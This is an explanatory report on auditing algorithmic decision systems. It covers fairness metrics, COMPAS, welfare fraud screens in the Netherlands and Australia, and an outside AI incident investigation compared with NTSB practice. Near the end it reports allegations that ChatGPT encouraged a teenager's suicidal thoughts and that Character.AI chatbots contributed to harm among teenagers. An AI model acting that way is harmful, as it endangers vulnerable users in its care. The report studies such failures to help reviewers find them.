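The critics seem right that this was not a full inquiry, and the investigators do not claim it was. Its access to raw transcripts sets a useful precedent, but it would be a bad precedent if other companies also copied OpenAI's power to choose the dates and exclude its own conduct.

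### Comparison with an air accident investigation

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents under federal law. It is independent of the airlines, the manufacturers and the regulator that certifies aircraft.

| Question | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation? | OpenAI invited them | Operators must notify the board immediately, and it needs no invitation |
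| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the questions | The board, which can widen the inquiry |
| What evidence can investigators demand? | None; they could only ask | Records, wreckage and testimony, with subpoenas if necessary |
| Can they test the equipment? | Not the main model | Yes, including aircraft parts |
| Who controls publication? | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The board, within legal limits on trade secrets and cockpit recordings |
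| What happens to recommendations? | They could not assess OpenAI's repairs | The board cannot order changes, but the Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations within 90 days |

The NTSB also relies on engineers from the airlines and manufacturers it investigates, because few outsiders understand a particular aircraft as well as the people who built it. These engineers work under the board's direction, and the board writes the analysis and decides the probable cause. An investigator of AI incidents could use a developer's staff in the same way without letting the developer set the questions.

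Air accident inquiries often take a year or more. An AI company may release several new models in that time, so a statutory investigator would need to publish early findings, as the NTSB does in preliminary reports. It would also need to secure evidence faster. Wreckage usually stays where it fell until investigators arrive, but logs can be lost in minutes, so the duty to preserve them should begin automatically when the developer discovers the incident.

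## Testing for unfair outcomes

An unfair system can run for years without anyone reporting an incident. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, scored students on the risk that they were claiming money they were not entitled to. A simple rule gave higher scores to students who were younger, in vocational education or living near their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this led to unequal treatment of students with a non-European migration background, which nobody noticed for over ten years. The government later apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. A reviewer can find such a pattern by comparing groups, which no student could have done from their own case.

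### The basic measures

Suppose a welfare agency uses software to choose which claimants to investigate for fraud. A reviewer can compare the software's results for different groups in several ways.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | People selected ÷ everyone in the group | How often does the software pick members of this group? |
| Impact ratio | The group's selection rate ÷ the most favoured group's rate | How far behind the most favoured group is it? |
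| Four-fifths rule | Impact ratio below 0.8 | Is the gap large enough to suggest discrimination? |
| False positive rate | Compliant people flagged ÷ all compliant people | What chance does a compliant person have of a wrongful flag? |
| Recall | Rule-breakers flagged ÷ all rule-breakers | How much of the rule-breaking does the software catch? |
| Precision | Rule-breakers flagged ÷ everyone flagged | How often is a flag correct? |

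The four-fifths rule comes from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that fairness researchers now use it well beyond employment. The rule is only a rough guide, and a ratio above 0.8 does not prove that a system is fair.

### A worked example

The figures below describe a hypothetical fraud screen for 10,000 claimants in two groups.

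| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Actual rule-breakers | 160 | 40 |
| Rule-breakers flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Compliant people flagged | 320 | 180 |
| Selection rate | 5% | 10% |
| Recall | 80 ÷ 160 = 50% | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 320 ÷ 7,840 = 4.1% | 180 ÷ 1,960 = 9.2% |
| Precision | 80 ÷ 400 = 20% | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% |

A compliant person in group B is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one in the other group. Both groups break the rules at the same rate, 2%, so a difference in honesty cannot explain the gap. If the agency reported only recall, the screen would appear to treat both groups alike.

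This fraud screen can pass or fail the four-fifths rule, depending on which outcome the reviewer compares. The rule was made for hiring, where selection is a benefit, but a fraud flag is a burden. If the reviewer counts avoiding a flag as the favourable outcome, 95% of group A and 90% of group B get it, and the impact ratio is 0.95, well above the 0.8 threshold. If the reviewer compares the flag rates instead, they are 5% and 10%, and the ratio is 0.5. A reviewer of a fraud screen should report both ratios, because almost any screen that flags few people looks fair on the first.

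Ratios can also hide the fact that a correction is useless. The agency could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging another 400 people in group A, which would help nobody in group B. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that audits can record an improvement in fairness when a developer has only made the model worse for everyone. Reviewers should therefore report how many people each change helps or harms.

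### Chance and sample size

The gap in false positive rates is 5.1 percentage points. Some of it could be chance if these claimants are a sample of the people the software will score. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary between samples, is:

√(0.041 × 0.959 ÷ 7,840 + 0.092 × 0.908 ÷ 1,960) ≈ 0.0069, or 0.69 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about 3.8 to 6.5 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap. The equal recall figures are much less certain because group B has only 40 rule-breakers. The true difference in recall could be as large as about 17 points in either direction.

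A reviewer should work out the necessary sample before collecting data. Tests commonly aim for 80% power, which means they would detect a real gap of the expected size four times out of five. If p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates, the number of compliant people needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 4.1% and 9.2%, this comes to about 370 in each group, or about 1,220 if the gap were half as large. A random sample with 370 compliant people would include only seven or eight rule-breakers, far too few to compare recall. Some communities are too small for any of these calculations, so the reviewer has to examine their cases in other ways.

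### When only investigated people have known results

The worked example assumes that someone knows which of the 10,000 claimants broke the rules. Real agencies usually know this only for the people they investigated, a problem that statisticians call selective labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail. A court never learns whether the people it detained would have reoffended, so a check limited to the people it released may overstate the accuracy of its predictions.

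Suppose the welfare agency investigates only the people its software flags. Every compliant person in its files was therefore flagged, so the false positive rate in those files is 100% for both groups. Recall in the files is also 100%, because they contain none of the rule-breakers the software missed. If the agency assumes that everyone it didn't investigate complied, it gets false positive rates of 4.0% and 9.1%, which are close to the true rates only because rule-breaking is rare. Recall still appears to be 100% when it is actually 50%.

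The distortion can also differ between groups. If caseworkers have investigated group B more readily in the past, they will have found more of its rule-breakers, and a model trained on their files may learn to flag group B more often. Selection rates avoid this problem because, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, a reviewer can compare them without knowing anyone's true result.

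For the other measures, the reviewer needs a random control sample of people whom the software did not flag. Investigators should check these cases together with flagged ones, without knowing which were flagged. In the example, 80 of the 7,600 unflagged people in group A broke the rules, so a random sample of 500 would probably contain about five of them. A sample of that size would be enough to confirm a false positive rate of about 4.1%, but recall could still be anywhere from about 31% to 76%. An agency that wants to know how much fraud it misses needs a much larger sample.

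Random checks burden people whom nobody suspects, and about 99% of this sample would be compliant. The agency can reduce the burden by starting with records it already holds and visiting homes only if it finds a specific discrepancy.

### COMPAS and the conflict between measures

COMPAS, the tool that started the dispute over fairness, rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had scored 5 or more, which ProPublica counted as higher risk.

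Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the score had similar precision for Black and white defendants. Among defendants rated higher-risk in ProPublica's data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also well calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

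Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the measures are connected. If p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends, then:

False positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

In the COMPAS data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a score had 60% precision and 60% recall for both groups. The formula gives false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. A developer could equalise these rates by setting a different cut-off for each group, but precision or recall would then differ between the groups.

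In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They required scores to be calibrated within each group, and people with the same outcome to get the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates, so a better algorithm cannot avoid the conflict unless its predictions are nearly perfect.

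This proof does not justify the higher false positive rate for group B in the welfare example, because the base rates there are equal. The reviewer should also ask how the developer measured the base rates. COMPAS researchers counted new arrests or charges, which depend on whom the police watch as well as on who commits crimes. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in preparing the data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, although it hardly affected the false positive rates.

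Chouldechova also shows how unequal false positive rates can lead to unequal jail time. If every higher-risk score added 30 days in jail, then at the false positive rates ProPublica reported, Black defendants would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants, among those who would not have reoffended.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

A score can be well calibrated and still be unfair if its developer chose the wrong thing to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the extra care automatically.

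At that cut-off, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. The program did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, and did so about equally well for both groups. But hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include practical barriers to getting care, distrust of doctors and discrimination. The program therefore scored sick people who had received little care as though they were healthier.

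Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could also enrol lower-scoring patients, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked patients at random from each level of risk.

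The developer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the developer and the researchers changed the program to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the cause because they had the program's inputs, scores and objective, as well as the patients' later health. A reviewer who tested only whether the program predicted costs accurately would have passed it. Reviewers should therefore ask what each training label records. In a welfare model, a label that appears to mean "broke the rules" may only mean that a caseworker once found the file suspicious.

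### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid such problems when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model flagged welfare applications for investigation using 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not nationality, gender or age. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, tested several versions with the city's help. Because of data protection law, the city ran the tests on applicants' records itself and gave Lighthouse only totals.

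The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it knew the results only for people whom its staff had already chosen to investigate. It also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. The first version produced these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
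| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On this measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The figure is 70% when measured by the false positive rate, because that rate counts only applicants who gave no reason for an investigation. It seems the better measure of the burden on innocent people.

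To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that deserved investigation counted for more if the applicant had a Western nationality and for less if not. The city did the reverse for the other cases. In tests on past applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked for it.

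In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants. It also sent more people to investigators, but was not noticeably better than caseworkers at finding the right people to investigate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023.

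Part of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The 95% interval for that gap would run from about −0.9 to 5.3 points, which includes zero. If both rates were twice as high, chance would be a less likely explanation. Stopping was still reasonable, because the city had promised a fair model and its project manager, Paul de Koning, could not say definitely that this one did not discriminate.

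The decision left applicants with an unfair process, because the city went back to relying on its caseworkers. Before the pilot, it had tested them too and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Few organisations test their existing process, but without that test a reviewer cannot tell whether a new system is better or worse than what it replaces.

The government never fully updated its public record to reflect the pilot. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and leads to fewer unnecessary investigations.

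### When demographic data are missing

A reviewer cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, and many organisations do not hold data on ethnicity, religion or disability.

| Method | Likely errors | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people, where the law allows it | Some refuse, perhaps most often those who distrust the agency | The agency holds sensitive data that it could leak or misuse |
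| Link the system's results to official records | Official categories may not match how people identify or how others treat them | A statistics office has to combine two sets of personal files, but can give the reviewer only totals |
| Estimate group membership from names and addresses | The estimates can understate or overstate gaps | Analysts attach a guess about race to people who have not agreed to it |
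| Search for clusters of people with bad results | The clusters may not match any community | Low, because the search needs no demographic data |

In the EU, the GDPR restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act permits an exception where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues say it is still unclear how the two laws interact. Asking people directly gives the most accurate labels if most of them answer. If many don't, the reviewer should report how many answers are missing in each group and how much the results normally vary, so that readers can tell a real difference from noise.

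The DUO case shows the value of linked records. According to Ad Valvas' *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, investigators first had to rely on students' surnames and assessments. Statistics Netherlands then supplied totals by migration background, which showed that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often even when the risk was low. Testing only the scoring rule would have missed that part of the discrimination.

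In the United States, analysts often combine a person's surname with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Random mistakes in these estimates make gaps between groups look smaller. If two groups were the same size and the estimates put a fifth of each in the wrong group, a real gap of 5.1 points would be measured as about 3.1 points. But mistakes that are not random can make a gap look larger than it is. This can happen if the method mostly identifies Black people who live in poor, segregated areas, and the system treats everyone in those areas badly.

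Studies have found that using estimates of people's race can make disparities look smaller or larger than they are. McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, conclude that the usual methods generally understate disparities. Their correction reduced the error by up to 84% in a test on North Carolina voter records. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites mortgage studies in which the estimates exaggerated disparities, and warns that results can depend heavily on how sure analysts must be of someone's race before assigning them to a group. A reviewer who uses estimates of race should compare them with a sample of people who have stated their own race.

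Holstege and colleagues tried to find the bias at DUO without demographic data. Their software searched for clusters of students whom DUO's rule often rated as high risk. The most affected cluster contained many vocational students who lived near their parents, as did groups that the rule was known to disadvantage. But those are also two of the three characteristics in the rule, so the search partly rediscovered the rule. Only the linked records showed that the rule disadvantaged students with a migration background. Clustering is useful for deciding where to look when nothing better is available, but a clean result should not be taken as evidence that a system is fair.

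### Who should choose the fairness measure

Statistics cannot settle which errors matter most, so someone has to decide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests basing that decision on the consequences of the score. Equal recall may matter most if a positive result only leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates if it leads to detention. Calibration matters most for a medical score that a doctor reads against a single cut-off. Smart Check was described as only triggering a second look, but investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so false positives deserved more weight than that description suggests.

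For a public system, elected representatives should choose the main fairness measure in public, after hearing from the people the system will affect and before anyone sees the results. For a commercial system, lawmakers or a regulator should set the minimum. The developer should not choose the measure, because it can pick one that its system already passes. The reviewer has the expertise but no mandate to decide how a city should share out the burden of mistakes.

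Amsterdam's officials consulted widely but made the choice largely on their own. City council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, later said the city had never settled the political questions of what bias is and what kind of profiling the city could justify.

The people affected may also reject the system altogether. The city's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded officials to drop age and other variables. In March 2022 the council asked them to end the experiment, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A Dutch state commission has since gone further, advising the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection,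 advises state commission*. Elected representatives need not accept such advice, but they should answer it before they choose a measure, because by choosing one they assume that the system should exist.

Whatever the official standard of fairness, the reviewer should publish selection rates, false positive rates, recall and precision for every group large enough to measure. Readers who disagree with that standard can then judge the system by another.

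## Finding failures that harm vulnerable communities

Reviewers can calculate error rates only for people who appear in the records and belong to groups large enough to measure. Many of the people a system harms most meet neither condition. To find them, a reviewer has to combine the agency's data with outside evidence, especially from legal aid lawyers, tribunals and claimants.

### Why averages and complaint counts miss people

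Suppose a benefits agency has 10,000 claimants, 60 of whom are deaf. Its software treats a missed phone call as a refusal to cooperate, so it wrongly stops payments to 30% of deaf claimants and 2% of the others. The overall error rate is 2.2%, only slightly above the 2% rate for other claimants, even though 18 of the 60 deaf claimants lost their income.

Failures that affect people with overlapping disadvantages are even harder to see. For example, a group of 1,000 disabled claimants and a group of 1,000 migrants might include 50 people who belong to both. If the software wrongly stops payments to 20 of those 50 and to 30 other people in each group, the error rate is 5% in each group but 40% among disabled migrants.

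Complaint counts miss people for other reasons. As with New York's hiring law, people may not know that software has harmed them or where to complain. Those who do know may be afraid to complain, such as a claimant who needs the agency's money for next month's rent or a migrant who fears that a dispute could affect a residence permit. Some people cannot read the decision letter or use a telephone helpline.

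Some people, such as a blind job applicant who cannot open a timed test, drop out before anyone records a decision. If an online form requires a smartphone to confirm identity, a homeless person without one never submits a claim, and the agency has no refusal to count.

### A procedure for finding hidden harm

A reviewer with little time should start with appeals and advice organisations, because the evidence already exists. A full search has seven steps.

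1. Map who is affected and who is absent from the data. Compare the agency's records with a census or household survey, and ask advice workers who is missing. If 10% of the people entitled to a benefit are disabled but only 3% of applicants are, check the application process before the algorithm. Look for proxies too, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines as features correlated with something else, such as a postal code that correlates with ethnicity.
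2. Analyse appeals and reversals. Work out how often each group appeals, how often it wins and how many cases the agency drops before a hearing. People who appeal are seldom typical, so their success rate is not the system's error rate. But one well-reasoned ruling can expose a rule that the agency applies to thousands of people.
3. Ask legal aid offices, helplines, ombudsmen and nurseries what they are seeing, and get dated counts as well as stories. Lawyers Weekly's *Legal Aid's robodebt concerns shut out by government* reports that Victoria Legal Aid in Australia received as many requests for help with social security in the first week of January 2017 as in all of January 2016. A jump like this cannot show what went wrong, but it tells a reviewer where to look.
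4. Interview people safely and pay them for their time. Meet away from the agency's offices, bring an independent interpreter and keep names out of the notes. The payment may count as income and reduce someone's benefits, so check the rules first. Arrange support for people who may become distressed, and do not promise to fix their case.
5. Run matched test cases that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's language. Include the steps around the algorithm, for example by calling the helpline in two languages. A false benefits claim can be a crime, so get the agency's written consent or use a copy of the system.
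6. Follow individual cases from the decision to its consequences. Read the letters, note the deadlines and find out whether the person borrowed money, lost a home or gave up a valid claim. A mistake that the agency corrects in two days may matter much less than the same mistake after a six-month appeal.
7. Return to the data and measure how common each failure is. If several people never received a warning letter, count the letters that came back undelivered and the payments that stopped afterwards. For a very small community, examine every case instead of a sample.

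Interviews show how a failure happens but not how often, so the last step matters even when the stories are convincing. That step can also clear the agency if the suspicion turns out to rest on two unusual cases.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim an allowance for part of the cost of registered childcare. The state pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimate, and later checks that they used the childcare and paid their own share. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, used the Dutch parliamentary inquiry and an Ombudsman's investigation to explain what went wrong.

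According to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), the tax authority ran a risk model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model selected suspicious applications for detailed checks, using citizenship as one indicator. If parents could not prove part of their claim, officials demanded the whole year's allowance back, even from parents who had acted in good faith. Some families had to repay about €30,000 for each of several years.

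Officials also targeted whole groups. After an organised benefits fraud came to light in 2013, the finance ministry set up a special team that assumed 80% of recipients were "bad" and 20% "good". While investigating one childminding agency, the authority unlawfully stopped paying allowances to groups of parents, but it eventually found no fraud.

Between 2012 and 2019 the authority labelled roughly 25,000 to 35,000 people as guilty of malice or gross negligence. The label was unjustified in 94% of cases. That figure includes cases where officials had not recorded or explained their reasons, so some of those people may still have made mistakes. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, debts pushed tens of thousands of families, often poor or from ethnic minorities, into poverty. More than a thousand children went into foster care, according to the same report, which does not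 give the number who would have stayed at home without the debts.

Reports from two childcare businesses prompted the data protection authority's investigation, according to DutchNews (2019). A daycare centre in Almere had realised that half its parents had lost their allowance and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven had noticed a tax official keeping records on parents with dual nationality. Staff at the daycare centre could see which parents were losing money, even though a single centre would hardly register in national statistics.

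The data protection authority's investigation led to a critical report in 2020 and a fine in 2021. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the tax authority should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014 but still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the tax authority replied that it had removed the data from its risk model in October 2018 and deleted all of it by mid-2020.

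Many people had the power to act sooner. Before Parliament passed the law in 2005, the Council of State's advisers warned against leaving out a hardship clause, but the one Parliament adopted was too narrow to help. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax authority appealed. The Council of State, which is also the highest administrative court, upheld full repayment until October 2019.

In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, but could not order it. That year the tax authority's chief legal adviser described serious problems in a memo. Officials left the memo out of the file, and Parliament did not receive the full text until December 2020, the month before the government resigned.

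The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) notes that the rule of law did eventually work. But a parent who received a demand in 2013 had to wait six years for the highest court to change its position.

### Robodebt

Robodebt used arithmetic instead of machine learning. Australia's Department of Human Services compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income from tax records. The software spread the annual figure evenly over the year's fortnights, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains.

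Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the next six. They correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. The software averaged their income over the whole year, which gave A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. The department then asked them to prove that they had not under-reported. If they could not, it demanded repayment, sometimes of benefits paid years earlier.

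The people most at risk had irregular work or could not find old payslips. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of those the department tried to contact did not respond, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2023). Non-responses also distorted the main measure of accuracy. The department said that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the remainder a 20% error rate. The true rate was probably higher, because people who gave up could also end up with a debt.

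The department tried to protect vulnerable people by marking their files, but staff decided that some markers did not matter for debt reviews, such as those for released prisoners and people with major caring responsibilities. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that markers often lapsed. One man who later died by suicide had told the department in 2015 about his depression and suicidal thoughts. The Royal Commission found that his file should have had a marker.

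The table lists the main warnings and who could have acted on them.

| Date | Warning | Who could act | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Government lawyers doubted that averaging was lawful; an internal analysis found that over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual calculations | Two departments and their ministers | Officials removed the mention of averaging from the proposal to Cabinet |
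| 2015 | Most people in the pilot did not respond | Senior managers at Human Services | They did not send the written results to the head of the department |
| Early 2017 | Welfare groups and front-line staff objected | The human services minister and the department | They improved parts of the process but kept averaging |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | The department's lawyers | They did not appeal, and the scheme continued |
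| 2017 | The Ombudsman investigated | The Ombudsman, who could compel answers | Officials concealed important information, and the Ombudsman did not examine whether averaging was lawful |
| 2018 | A law firm's draft advice raised the legal problem again | The Department of Social Services | Officials never had the draft finalised |

The tribunal did not publish the 2017 ruling, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily use it. The Ombudsman's report made matters worse by giving the scheme what the Royal Commission called "a veneer of legitimacy" (quoted in The Canberra Times, *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public*). Ministers and officials cited the report for years to defend the scheme.

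Court cases forced the government to act in 2019. It tried to avoid a ruling on averaging, but its Solicitor-General advised in September that parts of the process broke the law. In November, ministers stopped raising debts from averaging alone. National Legal Aid's *Robodebt report highlights the connection between the public good and legal assistance* (2023) credits Victoria Legal Aid's litigation with A$1.76 billion in cancelled and refunded debts for more than 443,000 people. The government had expected Robodebt to save A$4.8 billion, but it cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

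The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme could establish who knew what because it used its strong powers to gather evidence. It issued 180 orders for documents, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had acted corruptly. One had misled another department while preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission referred neither official for prosecution because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court.

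### Machine learning, simple rules and human policy

| Step | Dutch childcare allowance | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to check | Machine learning, and a human policy of suspecting whole groups | Simple rule: compare two income figures |
| Calculating the debt | Human policy: demand full repayment if proof was incomplete | Simple rule: spread annual income evenly |
| Handling objections | Human policy: apparently an internal instruction not to help the parents concerned | Human policy: recipients had to disprove the debt |
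| Collecting the money | Human policy: demand repayment for up to five years | Human policy: pay debt collectors a commission |

Removing citizenship from the Dutch risk model after a technical review could still have left families with ruinous debts. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that, in a separate case about a tax-fraud blacklist, investigators found that managers had told staff to treat nationality and appearance as signs of fraud. Changing an algorithm would not have removed that instruction.

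Robodebt applied the same formula to everyone, so a test of whether it treated groups differently might have missed its main fault, which was that the formula was wrong for anyone whose income varied. A reviewer who followed one casual worker's file from payslip to debt notice would have found the error quickly.

### Rotterdam's welfare scores

In an investigation published in 2023, journalists at Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *Wired* found a different kind of failure in Rotterdam, where a machine-learning model scored about 30,000 welfare recipients on their risk of breaking the rules. Through freedom-of-information requests, they got the model and, apparently by accident, the data on past investigations that the city had used to train it.

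The model used 315 characteristics, including age, gender, language skills and the length of a person's last relationship. The journalists changed one characteristic at a time and compared the scores. They also built profiles of imaginary claimants, such as a struggling single mother, to see how disadvantages combined. Women, parents, younger people and those with poor Dutch tended to get higher scores.

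The city had suspended the model in 2021, after an outside review warned that some of its data could produce biased results. Officials cooperated with the journalists and acknowledged that they could not rule out bias.

The profiles reveal the effect of overlapping disadvantages without requiring a large group of real people. But they show only how the model responded to a characteristic. A reviewer would need the results of the city's investigations to find out how many innocent people it investigated.

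### Chatbots used by children and people in distress

The same procedure can reveal harm from chatbots, but mapping the users is harder because children may lie about their age and many people tell nobody what they discuss. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that was over a million people. If the chatbot responded badly to 1% of them, that would be more than 10,000 people a week, but the average quality of responses across all users would still look excellent.

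Most chatbot conversations have no appeals process, so the reviewer has to rely more on crisis lines, schools, clinicians and bereaved families. Clinicians should help write the test conversations, and nobody should test a chatbot on a child who is actually in distress. The reviewer could run matched tests that present the same disclosure as coming from a 14-year-old and from an adult, in English and in Kiswahili, and at the start and end of a very long conversation. The last comparison matters because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as conversations grew longer, and a reviewer who sent only single messages could miss that failure.

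Families have made much more serious claims in court. The parents of a 16-year-old in California allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. Other families alleged that Character.AI's chatbots, which play fictional characters, contributed to suicides and other harm among teenagers. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of those cases, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

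A complete transcript can prove what a chatbot wrote, but on its own it cannot prove that the words caused a death or show how often the chatbot writes such things. A reviewer should treat each transcript as a lead, recreate the conditions as closely as possible, and then search a privacy-protected sample of real conversations for the same failure.

Official counts may not reveal these failures. From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require operators of companion chatbots to report how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the chatbot has become better at noticing distress. The count would omit conversations in which the chatbot missed a user's distress.

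### Who speaks for a community

Advocacy organisations know the law and can compare hundreds of cases, but their staff may never have claimed the benefit in question. People with direct experience know details that professionals miss, though no claimant can speak for all the others. Reviewers should recruit both, and look for people who belong to no organisation. They should also consult front-line staff, who hear from people before a dispute becomes a formal complaint.

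Consultation can also change the details of a harmful decision without changing the decision itself. When the Australian Council of Social Service, the country's main welfare advocacy body, objected to Robodebt in 2017, the minister addressed some of its complaints about how the process worked but did nothing about averaging or the demand that people disprove their debts. In a consultation record, this might have looked like a partial success.

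The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended consulting advocacy bodies before the government changes the social security system. That is sensible, but those bodies had already tried to warn ministers about Robodebt. A reviewer can consult affected people on the criteria, show them the draft findings, and publish each of their major proposals with the response to it, so that outsiders can tell whether the consultation changed anything.

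Recording people's vulnerabilities can help an agency protect them, but an agency can also use personal information to single people out. Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission wanted the benefits agency to record circumstances that make it difficult for someone to deal with a debt review, and to stop these markers from expiring automatically. Such records could have protected people from Robodebt. The Dutch tax authority, however, held personal information for years and used it to decide whom to suspect.

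An agency can reduce the risk by recording what a person needs instead of the reason. A caseworker can follow the note "Contact by phone and allow extra time" without knowing that the person has schizophrenia or has fled a violent partner. The agency should keep the marker out of its fraud models, log who opens it and let the person correct or remove it. A reviewer can check whether the agency does this by examining the access logs and the list of inputs to each model.

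People in poorer countries have little say over how evaluators test the most capable AI models. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by a network of ten government institutes. In each, the leading institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the 2025 test of AI agents, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belonged to the network, and Kenya's institute apparently ran no models. The people best placed to notice the scoring errors had little control over the tools, though the records do not show that this division of work caused the errors.

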